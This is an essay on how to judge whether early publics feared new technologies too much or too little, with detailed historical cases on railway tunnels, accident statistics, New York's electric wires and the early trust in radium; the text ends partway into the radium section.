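# Why early publics feared some new technologies too much and others too little

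## How to tell whether a public feared a technology too much or too little

People usually start using a new technology before anyone has measured its dangers well. Later generations, who have the measurements, can try to check whether people at the time worried too much or too little. A technology's early public is the people who encountered it in roughly its first two decades of general use, excluding its makers, regulators and specialists. Five histories suggest that early publics could fear a technology far too much or far too little.

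Steam railways began carrying large numbers of passengers in the 1830s, and according to popular histories, some people expected the speed to damage body or mind. Trains did kill people, but seldom in those ways. When electric lighting spread through cities in the 1880s, the overhead wires frightened many pedestrians. That fear looks quaint now because electric light is so ordinary.

Radium, a radioactive metal that Marie and Pierre Curie discovered in 1898, went into tonics, creams and luminous watch dials. It poisoned some of the people who bought it for their health. For much of the twentieth century, builders and shipyards used asbestos, a fibrous mineral that does not burn. Its dust scars the lungs and causes cancers that appear decades later. From the 1920s, refiners added a lead compound to petrol to make engines run smoothly. Senior public health scientists warned against it in 1925,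 but motorists kept using leaded petrol for another half century.

Most people today would say that the public feared railways and electric light more than the actual risk justified, and feared radium, asbestos and leaded petrol too little. Before asking why people who were wary of trains and wires trusted radium and lead a generation or two later, we need to establish that these errors really happened, which is harder than it looks.

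### Fear minus risk

Fear and risk can be compared on one scale, such as the chance of dying from a lifetime of ordinary use. If F is the chance people believed they faced and R is the chance they actually faced, the error is F − R, which is positive when they feared the technology too much and negative when they feared it too little. For example, passengers feared trains too much if they believed that trains would kill 1 in 100 of them when trains killed 1 in 10,000. If half the public is terrified and half is indifferent, their errors may cancel out in the average.

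Historians rarely have either number. George Gallup founded his polling institute in 1935 and made his name in the 1936 presidential election, as *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* recounts. All five technologies had reached the public by then, so the evidence of early fear comes from newspapers, diaries, sales figures, laws and court cases.

The sociologist Lazarsfeld (1950), in *The Obligations of the 1950 Pollster to the 1984 Historian*, complained that historians who describe past attitudes write something like a Gallup release without the tables. One of his examples is a history of the American Civil War in which "a growing number" of people wanted compromise and "the great majority" accepted the war, although nobody had counted how many people held either view.

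Laws are weak evidence of public fear too. Lazarsfeld recalls that the jurist A. V. Dicey looked for the shift in English opinion that must have come before the social legislation of the late nineteenth century, and found no trace of it except the legislation. Opinion may have followed the laws, or, as Lazarsfeld suggests, there may have been an undercurrent of feeling that never got into newspapers, pamphlets or speeches. Either way, a safety law shows that legislators were worried, but not how passengers felt.

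Newspapers are a slanted record of public opinion. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025), a study of how nineteenth-century American papers wrote about slavery, describes the press as highly partisan and strident, and notes that papers edited by white men survive more fully than others. A publication's readership could also be narrow. *HistoRAG* (2026), which examines how the West German magazine Der Spiegel covered computers between 1950 and 1979, cites an estimate of two million readers around 1961, most of them teachers, journalists, politicians and professionals. Letters to the editor are closer to ordinary opinion, but their writers probably used everyday words, so a search for technical terms misses many of them. *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026) used language models to classify the sentiment of individual mentions in scanned Slovene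 papers. Such software can process far more print than any historian could, but it cannot recover the opinions of people whom no paper printed.

Sales record what people did, but people's actions don't always reflect their fears. A worker may handle a material he fears because he needs the wage, and a household may refuse gas or electricity because of the price. Court cases come only from people who knew what had hurt them and could afford to sue. Even a poll would be incomplete because, as Lazarsfeld points out, a person who answers a question might never have asked it himself.

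Risk can be just as hard to reconstruct, especially when the harm is slow. *Malignant Mesothelioma Mortality* (Mazurek, Syamlal and colleagues, 2017) reports that mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen caused by asbestos, typically appears 20 to 40 years after exposure and can take as long as 71. American asbestos consumption fell after 1973, when it was 803,000 tons, but according to *Malignant Mesothelioma Mortality in the United States, 1999-2001* (Bang, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2006), new cases did not peak until about 2000 to 2004, at some 2,500 a year.

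For most of that time, death statistics undercounted the disease. Mesothelioma had no separate code on American death records until 1999. In one Massachusetts study, the older codes identified only 12% of cases, while searching the death certificates for any mention of the disease identified 83%. Bang and colleagues add that death certificates don't record exposure, and that the occupation listed may not be the one that caused the disease. A historian who accepted the official figures of 1970 would have put R far too low and might have concluded that the public's calm was about right.

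### Whose fear, and judged by what knowledge

Histories of technology often treat the fears of a few physicians and editors as those of the whole public. Regulators and the public can also disagree, so government policy is not a reliable guide to public fear. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes how a small 1998 study led many British parents to suspect that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. Vaccination rates fell, even though health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine throughout. Large studies found no link.

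With leaded petrol, by contrast, scientists were worried and the public was not, and the manufacturers contributed to this gap. *More or less precaution?*, David Gee's chapter in a European Environment Agency collection of case histories, reports that the industry had a virtual monopoly on research into leaded petrol from 1925 until the 1970s. A motorist in 1950 who thought the fuel harmless was wrong, but he was repeating the findings of the available research.

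That raises the matter of the yardstick. One can compare a public's fear with the risk as it could be known at the time, or with the risk as it is known now. Gee's chapter dates knowledge of the risk from asbestos to 1930, whereas mesothelioma remained a complete surprise until 1959. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in 1935 a well-informed doctor would have put an insulation worker's lifetime chance of dying from asbestos at 5%, that the true chance was 15%, and that the workers behaved as though it were 1%. Then:

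F − R(now) = [F − R(then)] + [R(then) − R(now)]

−14 points = −4 points + −10 points

Judged by today's knowledge, the workers feared asbestos too little by 14 percentage points. Only four of those points separate them from their doctor. The other ten reflect the state of medicine at the time, which the workers' good sense could not have changed. The knowledge of the time is the fairer standard for explaining why a public erred, while today's knowledge shows how much harm the error did. Neither standard is entirely free of problems, because what could be known depends on who was allowed to find out, as the leaded petrol monopoly shows.

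"False alarm" and "missed warning" are judgments made with today's evidence. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that later evidence shows did not exist or was negligible. A missed warning is one that was correct but that nobody acted on in time. A warning can therefore be a false alarm even if the person who raised it reasoned well. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Later work indicated that the mechanism in rats does not operate in humans. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody could have known this in 1977 and that the label was justified at the time.

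Many warnings have not yet been shown to be true or false. Hansen and Tickner call a case a regulatory false positive only if a government acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gives at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the risk was absent. A lack of evidence of harm is not enough, because often nobody has looked for it, or not for long enough.

### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken decisions

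People who take precautions against a danger that turns out to be imaginary were wrong about the danger, but whether they were wrong to take the precautions depends on how much they lost by taking them. Suppose a precaution causes a loss C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss L if it is. If the probability that the danger is real is p, the average loss is pL without the precaution and C with it. The precaution is therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

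With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The table shows what happens over 100 separate occasions at different values of p.

| Chance that the danger is real | Cost of taking all 100 precautions | Average loss from taking none | Precautions that prove unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 40 | 98 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 10% | 100 | 200 | 90 |
| 50% | 100 | 1,000 | 50 |

At the threshold, 19 in 20 precautions prove unneeded, yet people who take all of them do no worse than people who take none. At 10%, those who take every precaution do much better, even though nine in ten of their precautions prove unneeded. Someone who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that they were far too fearful.

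A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Weather forecasters use this rule, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by Roulston and Smith, applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose $60 of work, and a wolf would take $600 worth of sheep, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false. The American judge Learned Hand applied the same reasoning to negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that broke from its pier and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. He held that an owner must take a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the injury. Hand did not put numbers into the formula, and in most real disputes nobody could estimate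 them.

Cost figures are available for the swine flu affair of 1976. A new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner put the economic cost of the previous two pandemics at $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. Measured against those losses, the $135 million would set the threshold between 2% and 3.5%.

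That is too generous to the programme, because it assumes that vaccination would have averted the entire loss and leaves out what went wrong. The government suspended vaccination in December after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the lawsuits that followed nearly doubled the cost. If the cost was about $225 million and the vaccine would have averted only half the loss, the threshold rises to between 6% and 12%. Officials had some reason to think an epidemic was more likely than that, since as far as they knew every new strain had been followed by one. Hansen and Tickner conclude that even in hindsight the decision is not obviously wrong.

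The weakness in the case for vaccinating at once is that it compares vaccination with doing nothing. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but according to the minutes the committee never really discussed the idea. The case therefore has to rest on the harm that waiting would have done, which is smaller than the harm of a whole pandemic.

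False alarms also make people less likely to obey later warnings. Roulston and Smith account for this by letting the share of people who obey fall as false alarms become more frequent. In the simplest version of their model, with a precaution that costs very little compared with the loss, this raises the best probability threshold for issuing a warning from nearly zero to about 58%. The effect is smaller for rare events. When the audience is also very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5% of the expected cost. The C/L rule therefore works tolerably well for rare disasters but less well for monthly warnings.

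An early public's demand for safety measures does not show how likely people thought the danger was. Townspeople who wanted fences along a railway may have thought that an accident was quite unlikely but that fences were cheap.

### Three distortions of the record

Public fear can lead to safety measures that reduce harm, which later makes the fear look excessive. Imagine a city where steam boilers would kill 50 people a year without inspections. Newspapers print frantic editorials, the council orders inspections, and deaths fall to two a year. A century later, a historian reads the editorials, sees the two deaths a year, and concludes that the public feared boilers too much. But R should be the risk without the inspections, which was 50 deaths a year.

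Engineers expected the millennium bug to cause failures when 1999 became 2000, because many older computer programs stored years as two digits. Scientific American put spending on repairs at more than $100 billion in the United States and more than $250 billion worldwide. Little broke, and TIME describes how relief turned to derision. In KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024), the historian Zachary Loeb said that people often remember a threat as a joke after someone has worked to prevent it.

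Sceptics rightly point out that South Korea and Russia did little to prepare and still came through safely. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* answers that software makers sent their repairs worldwide, so the countries that prepared protected those that did not, and that code reviews and exercises had shown how much worse things would have been without the repairs. This seems enough to show that the bug was not a hoax, but it does not show how much of the $250 billion spent was necessary.

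People also retell striking mistakes more often than sound judgments. Suppose that of 100 new technologies the public overfeared 20, underfeared 20 and judged 60 about right. Humorists retell ten of the overfears because a wrong prophecy is funny, and campaigners retell ten of the underfears because people died. Readers who hear only these 20 cases will conclude that the public nearly always gets it badly wrong. Real collections have this problem. Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 alleged cases of needless regulation, mostly from a handful of earlier works, and only four survived their checks. They were writing in a European collection whose first volume had the opposite slant, since it contained only missed warnings. Railways, electric light, radium, asbestos and leaded petrol are famous cases too, so they can help to explain errors but cannot show how common errors were.

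Finally, some technologies disappear before anyone learns whether they were dangerous. Suppose a new heating gas went on sale in 1905, alarmed its first customers and was off the market by 1907. No one used it long enough to learn whether those customers greatly overestimated the danger or were right, so it will never be added to either list.

Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill pests and bacteria, was nearly abandoned out of fear. American regulators approved it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew approval in 1968, after studies found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review found the process safe in 1981, yet it remains uncommon, and many blame consumers' reluctance. Hansen and Tickner could classify the case only because scientists had kept testing, with more than 400 toxicological studies by 1982. Scientists don't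 keep testing a technology that fear has eliminated completely. A technology that people fear too little stays in use and keeps injuring people, and the injuries eventually show up in disease records. Among abandoned technologies, there are therefore probably more undetected cases of too much fear than of too little. This works against the boiler-inspection effect, in which successful precautions make justified fear look excessive, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

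## Railways and electric light: fears set against accident records

Trains and electric wires killed people suddenly and in public, so coroners, government departments and newspapers counted the deaths from early on. Their records make the risk easier to reconstruct than the risk from a slow poison. It is harder to establish what people feared, because some of the most quoted railway fears have no traceable source.

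### Railway fears that may be inventions

The most famous story about fear of railways concerns Germany's first steam railway, which opened between Nuremberg and Fürth in 1835. Bavaria's senior medical board supposedly warned that rapid motion would give passengers a mental illness, "delirium furiosum". The board reportedly wanted a fence at least six feet high on both sides of the track because it believed that even watching a train could cause the illness.

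In *Expertise Lost*, Joerges (1994) traced the story back through the people who had repeated it. The historian Heinrich von Treitschke used it to ridicule southern Germany, later historians copied it from one another, and Hitler retold it in *Mein Kampf* to mock experts. Researchers searched the Bavarian archives for the report without finding it, and the Nuremberg transport archive concluded that it had never existed. Joerges wrote partly as satire, but the historian Deutinger (2012) also calls the report a legend in *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“*.

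Deutinger describes the actual assessments that three members of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences wrote in 1815 of a horse-drawn railway designed by the engineer Joseph von Baader. One thought it would suit only certain districts, another wanted the state to keep supporting the idea, and the third attacked its mechanical faults and cost. According to Endres's *Warum wurde die erste Eisenbahn zwischen Nürnberg und Fürth gebaut?* (1985), merchants in Fürth also raised practical objections in 1825, complaining that the road was too narrow, that land would be expensive and that carters would lose work. The legend persisted despite the searches. A municipal file on the line's 125th anniversary, listed in Archivportal-D as *125-Jahrfeier der Eisenbahn* (1960), contains a quotation from the medical report.

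In a second story, Dionysius Lardner, a London professor and popular writer on steam, supposedly predicted that passengers on fast trains would die of asphyxia. Hooniverse's *Thursday Trivia*, a column on a motoring blog, states that no record shows he believed this. The column is a weak source, but Lardner's known writing supports its claim. Pragnell (2016), in *Early British Railway Tunnels*, describes an 1836 essay in which Lardner discussed smoke in tunnels. He reported that some 400 passengers a day went through a 700-yard tunnel at Leeds and generally did not object. In the narrow, mile-long Glenfield Tunnel near Leicester, he found the annoyance "very great", even in a closed carriage. Perhaps people retelling his complaint about smoke changed it into a prediction about speed.

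It was easy to attribute a foolish remark to Lardner because he had made real mistakes in public. He calculated that a train whose brakes failed in the Box Tunnel, near Bath, would reach more than 120 miles an hour. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the line's engineer, pointed out that Lardner had ignored friction and air resistance.

Even a genuine protest can be misleading if it is misdated. American Heritage notes that a widely reproduced American anti-railway poster, usually dated 1839, refers to a line built through Philadelphia between 1864 and 1867. The line's opponents had known railways for a generation.

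Even without these stories, there is evidence that speed frightened people. Pragnell quotes an early passenger, Thomas Creevey, who felt he was flying and could not shake off "the notion of instant death to all upon the least accident happening". Creevey was afraid of a crash, a sensible fear in a fast vehicle he could neither steer nor stop.

### Foul air and falling rock

The best documented early fears were about tunnels. In 1836, while companies were competing to build a line from London to Brighton, doctors testified to a House of Lords committee. One said that the air in a long tunnel would stagnate, fill with gases from burning coke and perhaps carry scarlet fever or smallpox. He would not let his patients travel to Brighton by any railway with a tunnel. A passenger on the Canterbury and Whitstable line felt suffocated halfway through its tunnel and doubted that he would have survived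 one twice as long. Engine smoke cannot have been the cause, because a rope hauled the trains through that tunnel until 1846.

Some of the alarm about railway tunnels came from people promoting competing lines. Nicholas Cundy, who was promoting a route to Brighton without tunnels, advertised that the loss of life from tunnels ought to make people pause. The people killed were construction workers, and as Pragnell points out, no passenger had yet died in a railway tunnel and only one tunnel was in use for passenger trains. John Herapath, the editor of the *Railway Magazine*, who warned his readers against "such holes of impurity", was also assistant engineer on Cundy's route. The entry on tunnels in Grace's Guide's *Engineers and Mechanics Encyclopedia 1839* blames most of the controversy on people with an interest in lines without tunnels.

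The same entry reprints a calculation by an engineer named Gibbs. A 100-ton train burns at most 50 pounds of coke in a mile, and Gibbs reckoned that this would foul 10,000 cubic feet of air. A mile of tunnel with a cross-section of 800 square feet holds 4,224,000 cubic feet, so:

10,000 ÷ 4,224,000 = 1 part in 422

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a wide tunnel, smoke that spreads evenly and air that clears before the next train arrives. A passenger just behind the engine would breathe much thicker smoke than the average.

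In 1837, doctors tested the air in the London and Birmingham Railway's new tunnel under Primrose Hill in north London, and Paris, Watson and colleagues published the results that year in *Health of tunnels*. According to Pragnell, the doctors made several trial runs and found the air dry, free from smell and clear for many feet above their heads. They judged the danger no greater than on an open railway or a turnpike road, and compared the experience to riding in a coach down a narrow street at night. But the tunnel was not yet open to through traffic, so they could not tell how a full day's trains would affect the air. Herapath printed this report with two other favourable ones and called them "the best specimens of twaddle" he had seen on tunnels.

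The doctors were mostly right about health, though the complainers had reason to object to the discomfort. Charles Storer, an American engineer who inspected British tunnels in 1862, found that one train climbing through the Box Tunnel could fill it with smoke despite its ventilation shafts. But the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railways, recorded 63 tunnel incidents between 1839 and 1870, and only 14 of them killed anyone. The three worst killed 37 people in total. The deadliest killed 23 people in 1861, when signalling errors let one train run into another inside the Clayton Tunnel on the line to Brighton. Patients who had kept away from that line on medical advice had avoided a real danger, but not the one their doctors had warned them about.

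People who feared that tunnels would collapse had better grounds. In 1842 the geologist William Buckland warned that passing trains would shake down the unlined rock in the Box Tunnel. The government's chief railway inspector said the rock was perfectly safe. In 1845 rock fell several times, including one block that weighed about a ton. For a while, nervous passengers could hire a carriage over the hill instead.

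Avoiding tunnels could be dangerous too. The Great Western Railway had planned a tunnel at Sonning, near Reading, but got permission to dig a cutting up to 70 feet deep instead, which left the line without a tunnel for its first 96 miles. On 24 December 1841, after heavy rain, one side of the cutting slipped on to the track. A train ran into the earth, and its goods wagons crushed the third-class carriages in front of them. Nine people died. A tunnel might have killed people in some other way, so one cannot simply blame these deaths on the fear of tunnels. But a Bristol newspaper had discussed six objections to tunnels in 1838 (temperature, impure air, damp, rapid motion, darkness and noise), and none of them helps to decide whether a tunnel or a cutting is more likely to bury a train.

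### Passengers who came anyway

On 15 September 1830, at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, a locomotive ran over and fatally injured William Huskisson, a prominent member of parliament, close to the prime minister's carriage. Fyfe's *On the Opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830* describes how the accident dominated the newspaper reports. The line opened to the public the next day and carried 6,104 passengers in its first week. Within five years it was carrying half a million a year, although its founders had planned mainly for freight.

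Some of these passengers were thrilled. The National Archives' *What was rail travel like in 1830?* reprints an account by a man known only as E.W.S., who travelled on the line within months of its opening. He wrote that he shot through the air "meteor-like", and he enjoyed watching fence posts seem to dance past the window.

Bouton, in *The Economy and Safety of different Modes of Traveling* (1865), recalled that the American public had regarded trains as much more dangerous than stagecoaches, and perhaps still did. People took the train anyway because it covered 300 miles in a day, when a coach needed four or five, and charged about half the fare, so ticket sales don't show that passengers thought trains were safe. Bouton also noted that newspapers everywhere reported a train crash, while news of a coach accident seldom travelled beyond the county. A public that learned about danger from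 newspapers would therefore tend to overestimate the danger of trains and underestimate that of coaches.

### The first full year of accident returns

An Act of 1840 required British railway companies to report accidents that injured people. The Peel Web's *Railway accidents* reproduces the return for 1841:

| Type of accident | Accidents | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the public, from causes beyond passengers' control | 29 | 24 | 72 |
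| The person's own negligence or misconduct | 36 | 17 | 20 |
| Railway workers, with no danger to the public | 60 | 28 | 36 |

The last row is incomplete, because the Board of Trade had not asked companies to report accidents that did not endanger the public. Even so, it contains more deaths than either of the other rows.

The first row shows an improvement. Accidents of that kind had caused 22 deaths and 131 injuries in the last five months of 1840 alone. Rear-end collisions between trains fell from 17 in eight months to five in the next nine. Officials credited the fixed signals, better tail lamps and proper timetables they had recommended.

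The officials were praising their own advice, but the drop in collisions was probably real. If the underlying rate had not changed, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance of so few of the 22 collisions happening in the later period. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the officials may have chosen where to divide the periods after seeing the data. The death count is weaker evidence, since the Sonning accident accounts for about a third of the 24 deaths. The version of the return on The Victorian Web (2018), which gives 71 injured instead of 72, adds that several of the worst accidents would probably not have happened without the bad weather.

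The collisions that some railway passengers feared in 1840 were happening about twice a month, and better signals and timetables could prevent them.

### Farr's calculation

William Farr, the statistician who set up Britain's system for recording causes of death, worked out the risk to passengers a generation later. Railway companies had reported a total of 105 passengers killed from 1866 to 1868, an average of 35 a year. In 1867 passengers made 250,598,982 journeys, not counting those of 84,418 season ticket holders.

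Dividing 35 by the ordinary journeys alone gives about 1 death in 7.2 million. Farr then allowed for the season tickets. He assumed elsewhere that a regular traveller made 600 journeys a year, and on that assumption season ticket holders add about 51 million:

35 ÷ 301 million ≈ 0.00000012

Railway travel caused 1 death in more than 8 million journeys. Farr concluded that no form of transport was safer than the train, and that horses and carriages were more dangerous.

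He also saw how this figure could mislead. There was a saying that the safest place a person could be was a first-class railway carriage. But the average journey was only 9.6 miles and took about half an hour, and almost anything looks safe for half an hour. A year contains 17,520 half hours, so Farr multiplied:

17,520 × 0.00000012 ≈ 0.002

People who spent the whole year on trains would therefore suffer 2 extra deaths per 1,000. The ordinary death rate for a man of thirty was 10 per 1,000, so constant rail travel would have raised it by a fifth.

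Both results are correct, but neither describes a real passenger's year. Farr thought that people could reasonably ignore added risks below 1 in 10,000. On his own figures, even a season ticket holder was under that line:

| Time on trains | Chance of being killed |
|---|---|
| One journey of half an hour | 1 in 8.3 million |
| A year of 600 journeys | 1 in 14,000 |
| A whole year without getting off | 1 in 480 |

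Farr was trying to price an insurance scheme, and the premium follows from the middle row. At a risk of 0.000072, £1,000 of cover costs £0.072 a year, or about one shilling and fivepence. The fair premium for a single journey was an eighth of a farthing, less than the value of any coin.

Farr himself said the figure of 35 deaths was understated. Death certificates for 1868 recorded 797 people killed on the railways, including 24 suicides, but the Board of Trade's returns, which the companies supplied, showed about 150. The law did not require every company to report, and Farr suspected that none of them counted people who died weeks after an accident. Reporters also had trouble getting information about accidents. Pragnell cites a complaint in *The Times* in 1839 that one railway had dismissed an inspector for telling a journalist about an accident.

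Excluding suicides, the death certificates show about five times as many deaths as the returns. If the companies had hidden passengers' deaths to the same extent, the true risk of death would have been about 1 in 1.6 million journeys, or 1 in 2,700 a year for a season ticket holder. That is probably too high, because many of the people missing from the returns must have been workers or people on the track; 714 of the 797 were men or boys. Even so, a regular traveller's risk may have been above Farr's threshold.

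Farr also found that the risk had fallen fivefold since the 1840s. He estimated that an early passenger faced a risk of about 1 in 1.7 million per journey, or 1 in 80,000 over a year of 20 journeys. He credited the companies' vigilance, which he attributed to their fear of paying large sums to the families of wealthy passengers. Because rich and poor travelled in the same trains, this vigilance also protected poorer passengers.

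### Were coaches any safer?

Travel was already risky before the railways, when people usually went by horse or coach, but hardly anyone had counted coach accidents. Bouton found figures for French mail coaches between 1846 and 1856, when 20 of 7,109,276 passengers died, or about 1 in 355,000. On British railways between 1850 and 1857, the yearly figures averaged 1 death in 8.1 million passengers, which makes the train look about 23 times safer.

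The comparison mixes two countries and measures risk per passenger when it should measure risk per mile. If coach passengers travelled much further than train passengers, coaches would look more dangerous than they were. Bouton put the average British railway journey at 16 miles. For the risks per mile to be equal, the average mail coach passenger would have had to travel 23 times as far, or nearly 370 miles. Even in 1853, the railways' worst year in the series, when 1 passenger in 2.8 million died, the average coach journey would have had to be about 130 miles. Trains were already taking over the long routes, so such averages seem unlikely. Under-reporting narrows the gap in risk but probably doesn't close it.

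Another of Bouton's comparisons is much weaker. None of the nearly 1.9 million passengers on a group of French railways was hurt in the first half of 1843, while coaches in the same region had killed 74 people in seven years. The choice of those six months favors the railways, since a train had derailed and burned near Versailles in May 1842, killing more than 50 people.

On the whole, people who thought the train more dangerous than the coach seem to have been wrong by the 1850s, but nobody has good enough numbers to tell whether they were wrong in the 1830s.

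### Railway spine

Railway accidents also harmed people who survived them. In 1866 the London surgeon John Eric Erichsen described patients who had walked away from collisions and later developed pain, weakness and poor memory. He attributed their symptoms to spinal cord damage, and doctors came to call the condition railway spine. Money was at stake in the diagnosis, as railway injuries were already causing significant litigation by the 1850s, according to Davidson's *Herbert William Page and the railway spine controversy*.

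Herbert Page, a surgeon to a large railway company, argued that fright alone could produce the symptoms. His employer had an interest in the claim that accident victims had no physical injury, but later evidence favoured Page's view. The American neurologist Francis Dercum examined the brains and spinal cords of two long-term sufferers under the microscope and found no damage.

The suffering was real whichever surgeon was right. Charles Dickens survived the Staplehurst derailment of 1865, which killed ten people, without a visible injury, but he was prone to fainting and sickness for the rest of his life. It was reasonable to fear that a crash could damage the nerves, but some people went much further. Harrington's *The Neuroses of the Railway* finds a recurring belief in anti-railway writing that trains were unnatural and at odds with the human mind and body. The accident records contain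 no evidence that uneventful journeys harmed healthy people.

The harm from railway accidents was immediately visible, and a coroner could usually identify the cause. Workers probably suffered most, followed by passengers and people on the track. Newspapers and inquests publicised the danger, as did doctors and promoters of rival lines. Passengers also got cheaper and much faster travel, which they could notice on their first trip.

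### The wires over New York

Electric lighting came to New York's streets in 1880, when the Brush company put up arc lamps along Broadway. An arc lamp gives light by driving a current across the gap between two carbon rods. Companies connected many lamps in one long circuit, which needed thousands of volts. In 1882 Thomas Edison opened a different system, which supplied small indoor bulbs at about 110 volts through cables under the street. A few years later George Westinghouse began selling alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. His system sent it through the streets at about 1,000 volts, then used transformers to reduce the voltage before it entered a building.

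The arc light and alternating current companies hung most of their wires from poles that already carried telegraph, telephone and fire alarm lines. The wires' poor insulation rotted in the weather. When a lighting wire sagged onto a telegraph wire, the telegraph wire could kill someone several streets away. An 1884 state law required companies in large cities to bury their wires, but most wires were still overhead five years later.

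In April 1888 a young pedlar named Moses Streiffer died after touching a broken telegraph wire hanging over a pavement. Over the next year and a half several linemen were killed at work. On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a Western Union telegraph lineman, climbed a pole near City Hall to work on wires that should have been harmless. One of them had crossed a lighting wire elsewhere, and the current killed him. His body hung in the wires for most of an hour, giving off sparks and smoke, while thousands watched from the street.

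Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the removal of unsafe wires, but the lighting companies won an injunction that stopped the city from removing the wires. In December a higher court lifted the injunction. City workmen then cut the wires down with axes and wire cutters, which left streets that had depended on arc lamps dark.

The overhead wires that frightened some New Yorkers were dangerous. Nobody could tell by looking whether a wire was live, and the company that owned it might not know either. But according to figures George Westinghouse published in *A Reply to Mr. Edison* in December 1889, electricity killed five people in New York in 1888, while gas killed 23, omnibuses and wagons 55, and streetcars 64.

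The city had about 1.5 million inhabitants, so a New Yorker's chance of being killed that year was about 1 in 300,000 by electricity and about 1 in 13,000 by one of those horse-drawn or street vehicles. A pedestrian who worried more about the wires than about the traffic had misjudged which was more dangerous.

Westinghouse had alternating current equipment to sell, and his comparison with gas is weaker than it seems. Far more homes and businesses used gas than electricity in 1888, so electricity may have killed more people per lamp in use. A citywide average also obscures the risk to linemen, a small group who faced much more danger than pedestrians.

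### Edison's campaign against alternating current

Westinghouse was answering Edison's article *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, published in the *North American Review* in November 1889. Edison had collected reports of nearly 100 deaths from electric currents, most of them among workers. The list was good evidence that high-voltage wires killed people, but it did not give the death rate, which also depends on how many people worked on or near the wires and for how long.

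Edison's company sold low-voltage direct current and was losing customers to Westinghouse. Edison had begun his campaign against alternating current before Feeks died. Edison's laboratory had helped the engineer Harold Brown, who killed dogs, calves and a horse with alternating current in front of reporters. Brown also worked to get New York to power its new electric chair with Westinghouse machines. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* printed letters taken from Brown's office that exposed his dealings with Edison's company.

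Edison had a commercial motive for his warning and drew weak conclusions, but part of what he said was correct. At the same voltage, the alternating current used for lighting is more likely than direct current to stop the heart. High voltage is also more dangerous than low voltage, as he argued.

Edison opposed burying high-voltage wires, arguing that faults would carry the current into manholes, houses and shops. He wrote that putting a nitroglycerine factory underground would not make it safe. Faults in buried cables did later injure people, but burial kept the wires away from pedestrians and from linemen working among a tangle of other companies' lines. Edison's own cables had been underground since 1882. If the public accepted that burial was no protection against high voltage, the obvious remaining remedy was a legal limit on voltage, which his system already met and his competitors'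 systems did not.

He also wanted to prohibit alternating current altogether, calling such currents "as unnecessary as they are dangerous". The physics of transmission shows why they were useful. The power delivered equals voltage times current, while the power wasted as heat in the wire equals the square of the current times the wire's resistance. Suppose a station sends 10,000 watts through a wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohms:

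| Voltage | Current | Power wasted in the wire |
|---|---|---|
| 100 volts | 100 amperes | 100² × 0.1 = 1,000 watts |
| 1,000 volts | 10 amperes | 10² × 0.1 = 10 watts |

Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the power lost in the wires to a hundredth. A low-voltage station therefore had to stand within about a mile of its customers or use a great deal of expensive copper. Transformers let a company send alternating current a long way at high voltage and still deliver it to homes at low voltage. Direct current had no comparable device at the time. A ban on high voltage would have removed one danger at the expense of most of the benefit, which insulating and burying the wires could preserve while still removing much of the danger.

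Cities and companies took the second course. New York kept moving its wires underground, and Edison's company merged in 1892 with a competitor that sold alternating current equipment. Insurers, worried mainly about fires, had been writing wiring rules since the early 1880s. In 1897 engineers and insurers combined the competing rules into the first National Electrical Code.

Electric wires, like trains, killed people immediately, and linemen bore most of the risk. Newspapers and Edison publicised the deaths, and Edison had far more money and fame than most people who warn about a danger. Users got a brighter light with no open flame or gas leaks, but some were nervous about electricity even at low voltage. Ike Hoover, an electrician who helped to wire the White House in 1891, recalled that President Harrison's family feared shocks from the switches and left the lights for him to turn off in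 the morning.

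## Radium and asbestos: enthusiasm set against disease records

Unlike trains and electric wires, radium and asbestos killed most of their victims years or decades after exposure, often through diseases that have other causes. To measure the danger, researchers had to trace people who had swallowed radium or breathed asbestos dust, estimate how much they had taken in, and wait to see what they died of.

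### Why doctors and customers trusted radium

In the first years of the twentieth century, doctors found that a sealed tube of radium placed against a tumour could shrink it. Radium cured some patients and became a standard treatment for some cancers of the skin and cervix. It also seemed to produce energy from nothing. In 1903 Pierre Curie and his assistant Albert Laborde showed that radium gives off enough heat to melt more than its own weight of ice every hour. Physicists then found traces of radioactive gas in the water of famous health spas. Doctors had never been able to explain the supposed benefits of spa water, and some now thought that the water carried this energy into the body.

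Radium's discoverers were celebrities. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) describes Marie Curie's visit to the White House in May 1921 to receive a gram of radium from President Harding. The American Medical Association approved radium solutions for swallowing and injection in 1914 and withdrew its approval only in 1932, so someone who drank radium water in 1920 was following respectable medical opinion.

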